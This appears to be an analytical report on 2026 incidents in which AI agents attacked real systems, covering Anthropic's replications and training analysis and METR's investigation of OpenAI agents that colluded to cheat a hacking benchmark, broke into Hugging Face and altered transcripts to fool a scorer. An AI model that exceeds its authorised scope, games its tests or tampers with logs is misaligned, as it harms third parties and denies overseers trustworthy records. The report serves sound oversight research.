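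Opus 4.7's answers suggest that it also knew its target was real. When asked, it said that the target was real 89 percent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 percent of the time. It generally assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It also found accounts on the site with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. These accounts would have made the site look more like part of an exercise.

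Resampling confirmed that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on authorisation. In unedited replays, it acted against the real site in about 69 percent of cases. Adding a domain record that showed a business several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at about 67 percent. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than attacking. A prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

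Opus 4.7 could have worked out for itself that its actions were not permitted. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded this every time. Without those questions, it raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays.

| Model | How it described the systems it attacked | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
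| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of the scope |
| Internal research model | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet, and finally a real company | A statement in its reasoning that the situation was real, or permission to give up |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A clear prohibition on access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Anthropic did not replay this incident |

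All four models assumed that anything they could reach was a permitted target, and none seriously tried to find out what it was allowed to do. A false belief that they were in a simulation was not the common cause of the attacks. Only two of the models expressed that belief, and weakening it in one of them, Mythos 5, did not reduce the attacks. The July account was right that a clear statement of scope would have helped, but it treated the models' assumptions as more reasonable than they were.

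The evidence also weighs against its tentative suggestion that more advanced models behave better. That suggestion relied on the newest of the three models stopping by itself, which it rarely did again. The oldest of the four had repeatedly tried to abandon its task, and the worst conduct came from Mythos 5, one of the most capable.

### Repeating the incidents in simulation

A few transcripts can't show how often a model behaves like this, so Anthropic built new tests. One was a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. An automated auditor, itself a model, ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the tested model, for example, faked an identity, planted a malicious package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

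Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate was much lower for the newer models, at 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, but it was lower still for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, at 21 and 22 percent. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been unusually bad, and the figures don't show that each generation improves on the last.

The test is confounded because a model that decides it is in a simulation is correct in this case. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. It never caused severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real, and the two newer models caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

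This could mean that the models rationalise, or that they noticed clues that the setting was artificial, such as messages from supposed humans that were written by a language model and read that way. Researchers therefore can't treat 82 percent as an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack real systems. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all faced the same kind of artificial setting, although some may be better than others at recognising it.

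Anthropic also tested whether models would probe or break the boundary of a simulated sandbox during ordinary coding work they could not otherwise complete. Mythos 5 did so in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the problem extends beyond hacking tests. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 did worse on this test, at 70 percent.

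In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 percent of runs. The production models' results are reassuring about this particular chain of attack, but Mythos 5 didn't attack either, so passing one scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

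Replaying old transcripts with newer models gave similarly uneven results. Opus 5 always declined to proceed from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, but almost never declined from the point where the internal research model had begun to engage its neighbours.

The UK AI Security Institute's test offers a comparison outside Anthropic's own simulations. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, so a mistaken belief that the network was closed is a much less plausible excuse for what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the model's conduct in that test.

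On the same day in October, AISI (2026) published its own investigation of how alignment failures had contributed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware they were being evaluated.

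That disagreement is hard to settle with further tests of the same kind, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better than it otherwise would. It may feel free to attack if it decides that nothing around it is real, as in the capture-the-flag scenario, or it may behave well because it thinks someone is judging its conduct. A low score is therefore reassuring only if researchers can show that the model was not reacting to the test.

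The same caution applies to Siren, an evaluation Anthropic released in November. It gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful resources outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent. For the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2, the rates were between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. The models made fewer attempts when the rules were explicit, which is consistent with the results of resampling Opus 4.7.

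### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then tried to trace the biased reasoning to something in the models' training, but did not find a single cause. It first built 12 scenarios to provoke such reasoning and ran each five times per model. A grader scored the results from 1 to 10, with 1 the best. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7, Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, and Mythos 5 about 4.

Most of the older models scored worse than Mythos 5, with averages between about 4.5 and 5.9. Yet Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were far less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario, so biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, can't fully explain the difference. Greater persistence or a greater readiness to take risks may have contributed.

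Anthropic next searched its reinforcement learning records. It found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for the five models it checked. In the most common form, the model's reasoning included an acknowledgment that it was breaking a rule and an argument that the tests would not check for this. The rates fell or stayed level during training, so Anthropic concluded that its training environments were not directly encouraging biased reasoning.

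The closest match to the incident was rarer, occurring in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most involved operating a computer or website in a faulty task whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox.

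The model was right about the sandbox, because such training mostly takes place in imitations of real websites. Anthropic suggests that this may have taught its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, which is plausible but not yet established. The behaviour also became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, whereas one would expect it to become more common if training had been steadily rewarding it.

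Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included a few early training environments in which the task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other left these out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks removing those environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

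To test the idea, Anthropic trained a new branch from a checkpoint in the middle of Mythos 5's training, using a broader set of such environments. Biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 in the new branch, and 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5. Because the new branch and the finished model both started from the same checkpoint, comparing them gives much better evidence than comparing models with different training histories.

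The experiment is still better evidence for a remedy than for a cause. The new branch used more environments than Anthropic had removed, and the experiment measured biased reasoning, not attacks on outsiders. It also did not isolate the effect of the penalty for clarifying questions, which could plausibly have mattered in a model that needed to ask whether it was allowed to continue. Anthropic could test this by retraining from the same checkpoint, changing only the penalty, and testing both versions in the capture-the-flag scenario.

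## Independent investigators: scope, access and the right to publish

Anthropic designed the experiments on its own models, and its staff interpreted the results. They had already had to withdraw one verdict. Outside investigators can ask questions a developer would rather avoid, but only if the developer gives them access, hands over the records and lets them publish the answers. The fullest published example is METR's investigation at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research.

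### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate a model's behaviour after an incident. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day and started work that evening. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how OpenAI had put its data together and to run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August to study a much larger set of transcripts. METR published the report on 26 August.

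For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out in a private draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

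The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the cheating. If they had published after two days, they would have misdescribed how the agents worked together.

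METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, which probably helped it get the larger dataset. If a developer expects an investigator to report a gap in the data, it has a good reason to fill the gap first.

The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR had asked to speak with people who were investigating the incident, and it asked them about the agents' behaviour and how the data was constructed, so the interviews were unlikely to explain why on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

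METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to run OpenAI's models, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading, although it had already found in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that AI agents have much worse judgment than human experts. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that had been interfering with this analysis and raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

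The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out resampling, one of the methods that had led Anthropic to change its mind about Mythos 5. OpenAI may still be able to let investigators run a copy in a sealed environment, since it encrypted the model rather than deleting it.

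### The questions METR could ask

The agreement limited METR to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour.

The first six closely resemble questions in METR's July proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three other topics from the proposal were out of scope:

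- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how OpenAI could correct it.

METR also agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. It did not examine whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so it could not check OpenAI's claims.

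These limits stopped METR from following up some promising leads. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but investigating it was out of scope.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the one Forlini reported, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, though METR could not confirm this. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, and METR's transcripts support this.

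The alert of 27 June fell within these dates, but none of the seven questions was about how staff responded to it. Even when an investigation's scope covers the right dates, the investigator may be unable to examine the most important decision made in that period.

OpenAI's added question was reasonable, and METR answered yes, because impossible tasks had driven agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But by that answer the test was partly to blame, while the three omitted topics concern the model and its training. A narrow scope made sense for a two-day visit, but once the investigators had returned twice and had more than four times as many transcripts, OpenAI could have let them at least consider whether they had seen signs of a wider pattern.

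### What the investigators found

METR found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a collective effort to cheat the test. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so hundreds of them collaborated on ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and to a lesser extent to steal answers. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of the research model and about 5 percent were Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents. Some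 agents also tested ways to falsify their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

METR's explanation of the agents' motives rests mostly on their chains of thought, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. This evidence is somewhat more convincing here because it counts against the agents. Many of them acknowledged that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway, whereas Mythos 5 wrote excuses for carrying on. It is less certain that the agents wanted to help their peers, as they stated, and METR could not test this by changing the messages and rerunning the research model.

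METR also gave some information about the agents' prompt, which OpenAI's technical report had left out. According to METR, the agents were told to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. This limited their method, which is not quite the same as telling them to stay away from other people's systems.

METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's figure for tasks that no model had ever solved was lower, at 22 percent. If both figures are right, models have passed tasks with some of these targets by a route the designers did not intend.

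### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI agreed on the questions with METR, set the dates, supplied the data and paid for the computing. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. A critic could reasonably call METR's independence nominal, because METR wrote the conclusions but OpenAI controlled almost everything they could cover. Experts cited in a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia have a related concern that developers choose their own reviewers.

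METR itself provides some of the best evidence for this objection. In a footnote, it says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

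METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. It argues that involving outsiders early is very valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when METR asked. It hopes other developers will follow OpenAI's example.

The admission does little to undermine METR's claims about the agents, which are specific and in many cases embarrassing for OpenAI. The report's tone and omissions call for more caution. METR praises OpenAI's cooperation but makes no finding about whether the company's staff acted well, because that was out of scope, so the report provides no evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well.

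METR depends on developers for access more than for money. It is funded by donations and accepts no fees for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew these, METR would keep operating but have much less to study.

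The case for early access is still strong. METR arrived nine days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers, while OpenAI's researchers were still working out what had happened and could collect data on request. Investigators who arrive months later may have more time and better terms, but they depend on what the developer has kept and what people remember. METR could have accepted the same terms for the first visit and asked for a wider scope when OpenAI invited it back.

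### How METR disclosed the redactions

When OpenAI wanted to remove something from the report, METR tried to agree with OpenAI on a description of the missing material. If OpenAI had cut something important and the two could not agree on a description, METR would have told readers in its redaction summary statement at the top of the report.

Readers of such a statement know whether something significant is missing, even if they do not know what it is. They still have to trust METR's judgment of what is significant.

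METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed METR to publish only 30 of them word for word. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with brackets. Paraphrasing makes the agents' reasoning harder to check, but the brackets show readers which words are METR's.

OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. This is a greater loss, because METR's remit already excluded what in the training had caused the behaviour. Readers learn that the model was highly persistent and that, as METR understood it, OpenAI had not built it specially to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but they learn little about what made it so persistent.

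METR could have been more open about the other edits. It says only that OpenAI's feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. A short list of those changes would have let readers judge how much they mattered.

### Redactions and vetoes at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are. Reviewing a risk report differs from investigating an incident, but it raises the same problems of access and publication.

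For its 2025 review, METR received an unredacted sabotage risk report, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It tried to tell readers wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. In March 2026, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automated research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely. METR published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, so readers could see what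 METR had thought before the revision. An incident investigator could publish successive versions in the same way.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the most restrictive terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

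In a much larger assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing to that progress. It had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

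Anthropic cut a great deal when it had only a right to redact, though it cut nothing when it had a veto. This is probably because the reviewers in the redaction case had seen how the company develops its models, while those in the veto case had seen one document. A developer will want to keep more secret when investigators see more, so better access without tighter limits on redaction can produce a report that is harder to check.

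A veto can also affect a report without being used, because reviewers who know that a company can stop publication may choose milder words from the start, which leaves no visible redaction. Jurkovic and colleagues give no sign of having done this, but METR's footnote on the OpenAI investigation shows that concern about a developer's reaction can influence drafting even when the developer has no veto.

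Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the heavy redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

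His argument is plausible for a report on how to build better models faster, but the redaction kept important analysis from readers. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Readers cannot examine the basis for the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

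The same argument is weaker for an incident report. An account of how a model broke into a company gives competitors little help in training a better one, though long passages of the model's raw reasoning might help them. The affected party also has a legitimate interest in knowing what happened.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who had worked on the OpenAI investigation, went further after reading her colleagues' findings, writing that the models seemed to have already crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's willingness to contradict a company in public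 is better evidence of its independence than its policy on fees.

### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

In September, Anthropic said that METR would investigate all four of its incidents. The announced terms are much better than those at OpenAI. The two sides can extend the initial eight-week period, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for the wider pattern that it had to ignore at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

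If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by then. Its widely reported November study of Anthropic covered research and development, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. The delay is not yet a reason for suspicion, since METR needed four weeks to turn a planned two-day visit to OpenAI into a report.

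The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, would be a good place to start. Anthropic has studied it in the least depth, so METR would have to develop its own explanation instead of mainly testing Anthropic's.

METR should also ask why Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how badly its models could behave. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of being simulated or real. It has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain. Outsiders are well placed to look for them because they did not design the existing tests.

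METR has investigated OpenAI's incident, is investigating Anthropic's and has discussed reviewing AISI's. If its methods miss something, perhaps because it relies so much on AI models to read transcripts, the same error could appear in all three investigations. Irregular, a small firm, has already affected several developers with one faulty environment. Developers could reduce the risk by letting a second team check a sample of METR's work.

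### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR researchers access close to that of its own staff. They have company computers, office space and the same kind of internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

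METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. A developer that cuts something merely because it is embarrassing should therefore expect a public complaint.

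The limits on publication are still unclear. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* gives customer data, privileged information and model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact, while Reuters says METR cannot see them at all. The November study was heavily redacted, but McCandlish says that work began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them, so it does not test the new terms.

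The table compares METR's main engagements, for which it charges no fee.

| Engagement | Scope | Access | Payment | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July–August 2026 | Seven questions about the agents | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data and nine researchers, but not the main model | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
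| Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, 2025 and March 2026 | Anthropic's written case | Unredacted reports and other internal material | No fee | In 2025, METR tried to flag conclusions that used non-public evidence |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | One section of a risk report | The internal report only | No fee | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Anthropic's research and development, August–November 2026 | Speed of progress and AI's contribution | Internal data and staff interviews | No fee | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
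| Anthropic's four incidents, from September 2026 | All four incidents | Transcripts, including some from other periods, and staff | No fee | No veto, if the October terms apply |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | No fee | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR can criticise |

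Companies that expect lawsuits after a serious incident often hire experts to assist their lawyers, as OpenAI partly did with CrowdStrike. If Anthropic did the same, the exclusion of legally privileged information might prevent METR from seeing the most detailed technical findings. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping its factual reconstruction of an incident separate from its legal advice.

Most other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Only METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Prior approval is easier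 to justify for that review, because a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic also says that evaluators of frontier models need the freedom to publish, and its first tier does not meet that standard.

Anthropic seems to have agreed to these terms only after some resistance. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful after an incident, when employees may need to explain a colleague's mistake or a manager's decision.

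Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison shows how small the METR team is. Large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

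Krell is right that six people cannot audit everything Anthropic does. They could still be very useful after an incident, because they would already have accounts, contacts and some knowledge of the systems, so they could start work the same day. The lack of rotation may be a more serious weakness, since people who share an office with the staff they assess can gradually adopt those staff members' assumptions. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a public authority that a bank cannot turn away.

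OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, but UA.News still described it as a promise in mid-October. To match Anthropic's terms, OpenAI would have to give up the power to redact any non-public information, a power it held over METR's August report. It would also have to let evaluators examine its practices, including how it trains its models and how its staff respond to warnings. OpenAI excluded both of these subjects from the Hugging Face investigation.

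## How far transcripts and logs can be trusted as evidence

Good access helps an investigator only if the records are complete and accurate. In the Hugging Face case, the records might have been incomplete or inaccurate, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts and the agents had been able to change some of them. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up inside Artifactory, OpenAI's store of software packages. It checked them against each other and published the results, including those that weakened its own conclusions.

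The copy contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were file fragments, because agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. METR grouped the fragments into about 6,000 files and counted about 63,000 other messages.

Working out who had written each message was harder. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, and its published timeline shows that the July board began with requests that needed no login. Agents also made up their own names. On 13 July, 19 of them published keys that others could use to verify their messages, but by the end of that day they had signed only 429 messages (author's total). To identify an author reliably, METR had to find the point in a transcript where an agent wrote the message.

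### Measuring what was missing

METR started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during its first visit. OpenAI searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method could find transcripts containing the words the searchers expected, but it couldn't show how many other agents took part.

METR drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a writer in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and traced 25 percent. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI put the true figure at roughly 30 percent. By that estimate, the first set of transcripts lacked whoever wrote more than two-thirds of the attack messages.

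On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of data but also offered to publish with the existing set if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying a complete set would take much longer to assemble. It provided the broader set only after its own test confirmed how much was missing.

OpenAI selected the new set with a much simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board, but readers can see this limitation from the rule itself.

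METR then sampled another 100 messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more, but could not trace the last one. (The rows in METR's published table add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice. This hardly affects the result.)

The sample supports a range of values for the true share of messages whose authors are in the dataset. The lower end of the exact 95 percent interval is the share p at which METR would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of tracing 99 or more messages out of 100:

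p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p) = 0.025

This gives a p of about 94.6 percent. The upper end is about 99.97 percent, the value of p at which the chance of tracing 99 or fewer is 2.5 percent. The table applies the same method to the other counts. The author calculated the intervals.

| Transcripts | Messages tested | Traced | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, METR's test | 15 about the attack | 3 to their author | 4 to 48 percent |
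| First set, OpenAI's test | About 300 about the attack | About 25 percent to their author | 20 to 30 percent |
| Full set | 100 of any kind except files | 99 to their author | 94.6 to 99.97 percent |
| Full set | The same 100 | 93 to the exact action | 86.1 to 97.1 percent |

METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because the sample is also consistent with a figure just under 95%. But the search was designed to catch every agent that used the board, so METR had good reason to expect a high figure before drawing the sample.

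METR also estimates that its transcripts record a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. This figure is lower because many transcripts have gaps. Some end before the agent stopped, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran commands, reset to an earlier state. A reset also wiped the agent's recent memory, and one agent reasoned about seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

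METR used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the board. The calculation first gave 7.5 percent, and METR lowered that figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The lower figure fits the message sample, but readers can't check the adjustment.

All these percentages describe the main board. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory, through an outside file service, and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the forbidden communication within Artifactory. METR found this estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully. METR's scans suggest that agents sent only a small minority of relevant messages elsewhere. The dataset is therefore good enough to describe what most of the agents did, but it can't rule out that a small group did something worse that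 the dataset doesn't capture.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which METR needed to work out the order in which the agents acted. It looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that printed the date, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the real time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test favoured stretches with many known times, so METR's sequence of events is reliable for the main stages of the attack but less reliable for the start or end of a single run.

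### What the agents could have changed

METR found that agents had altered small parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts. The alterations it found were obvious and looked like experiments. It also searched for subtler changes and for agents that had altered many entries to achieve a goal, but found neither.

METR could not rule out undetected alterations, because an agent could have altered its transcript well enough to leave no trace. METR argues that there was a large gap between the crude tests it saw and an alteration of that quality, and that it would have expected to see some cases in between. That argument is fair, given that there were nearly 1,300 transcripts to look through. It is weaker because the automated search missed several of the crude cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, which also means the 7 percent figure is a minimum.

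METR also looked for agents that had rewritten or deleted earlier entries. Many wanted to, but METR saw none succeed by 13 July. Between then and 19 July, a period for which METR had no transcripts, agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems, which could have given them new ways to tamper with entries.

OpenAI could have altered the transcripts too. It attested that they were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction, but METR had no direct access to the systems that stored them. The message sample offers some protection against withheld transcripts. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of many agents that wrote on the board, many messages there would have had no identifiable author, and METR found only one such message in 100. This protection is limited because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

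Hugging Face had its own records and reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had no control over these records, and an agent with administrator rights at OpenAI could not have used those rights to change them. They could still have been altered, since agents had taken control of at least one Hugging Face machine. Even so, matching the 17,000 events to actions in the transcripts would be a much tougher test than comparing two sets of OpenAI's records.

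### The late copy and the locked model

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Agents had ample opportunity to tamper with the board before then. They gained administrator rights over Artifactory around 13 July, towards the end of the period METR studied, and over the group of machines that ran it by 19 July. Axios reports that an internal model in a separate test run used signing keys left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential, so the agents METR studied may not have been the only ones able to change records.

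METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the board. The agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but METR saw no attempt succeed, and they had little reason to destroy messages they were using. METR is probably right about the period it studied, but it has much less evidence for the following week.

The 100-message sample can't show whether messages were deleted, because METR drew it from the copy of the board, which would not contain deleted messages. To find deletions, an investigator has to start from the transcripts and look for messages that an agent posted but that are missing from the board. METR built a database that could help, with about 110,000 apparently distinct messages from the transcripts, compared with about 70,000 messages and files on the board. METR attributes the difference mostly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and partly to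 duplicates. METR's view would be better supported if someone checked a random sample of the surplus and found no messages that had posted successfully and then disappeared.

OpenAI could have copied the messages every night after the alert of 27 June and stored the copies where the agents couldn't reach them. Investigators could then have compared the copies to see whether anything had disappeared.

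METR could not resample the main model, a research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI had announced this on 28 July, the day before METR arrived. METR could still use Sol, but Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the attackers, and experiments on it would reveal little about the research model.

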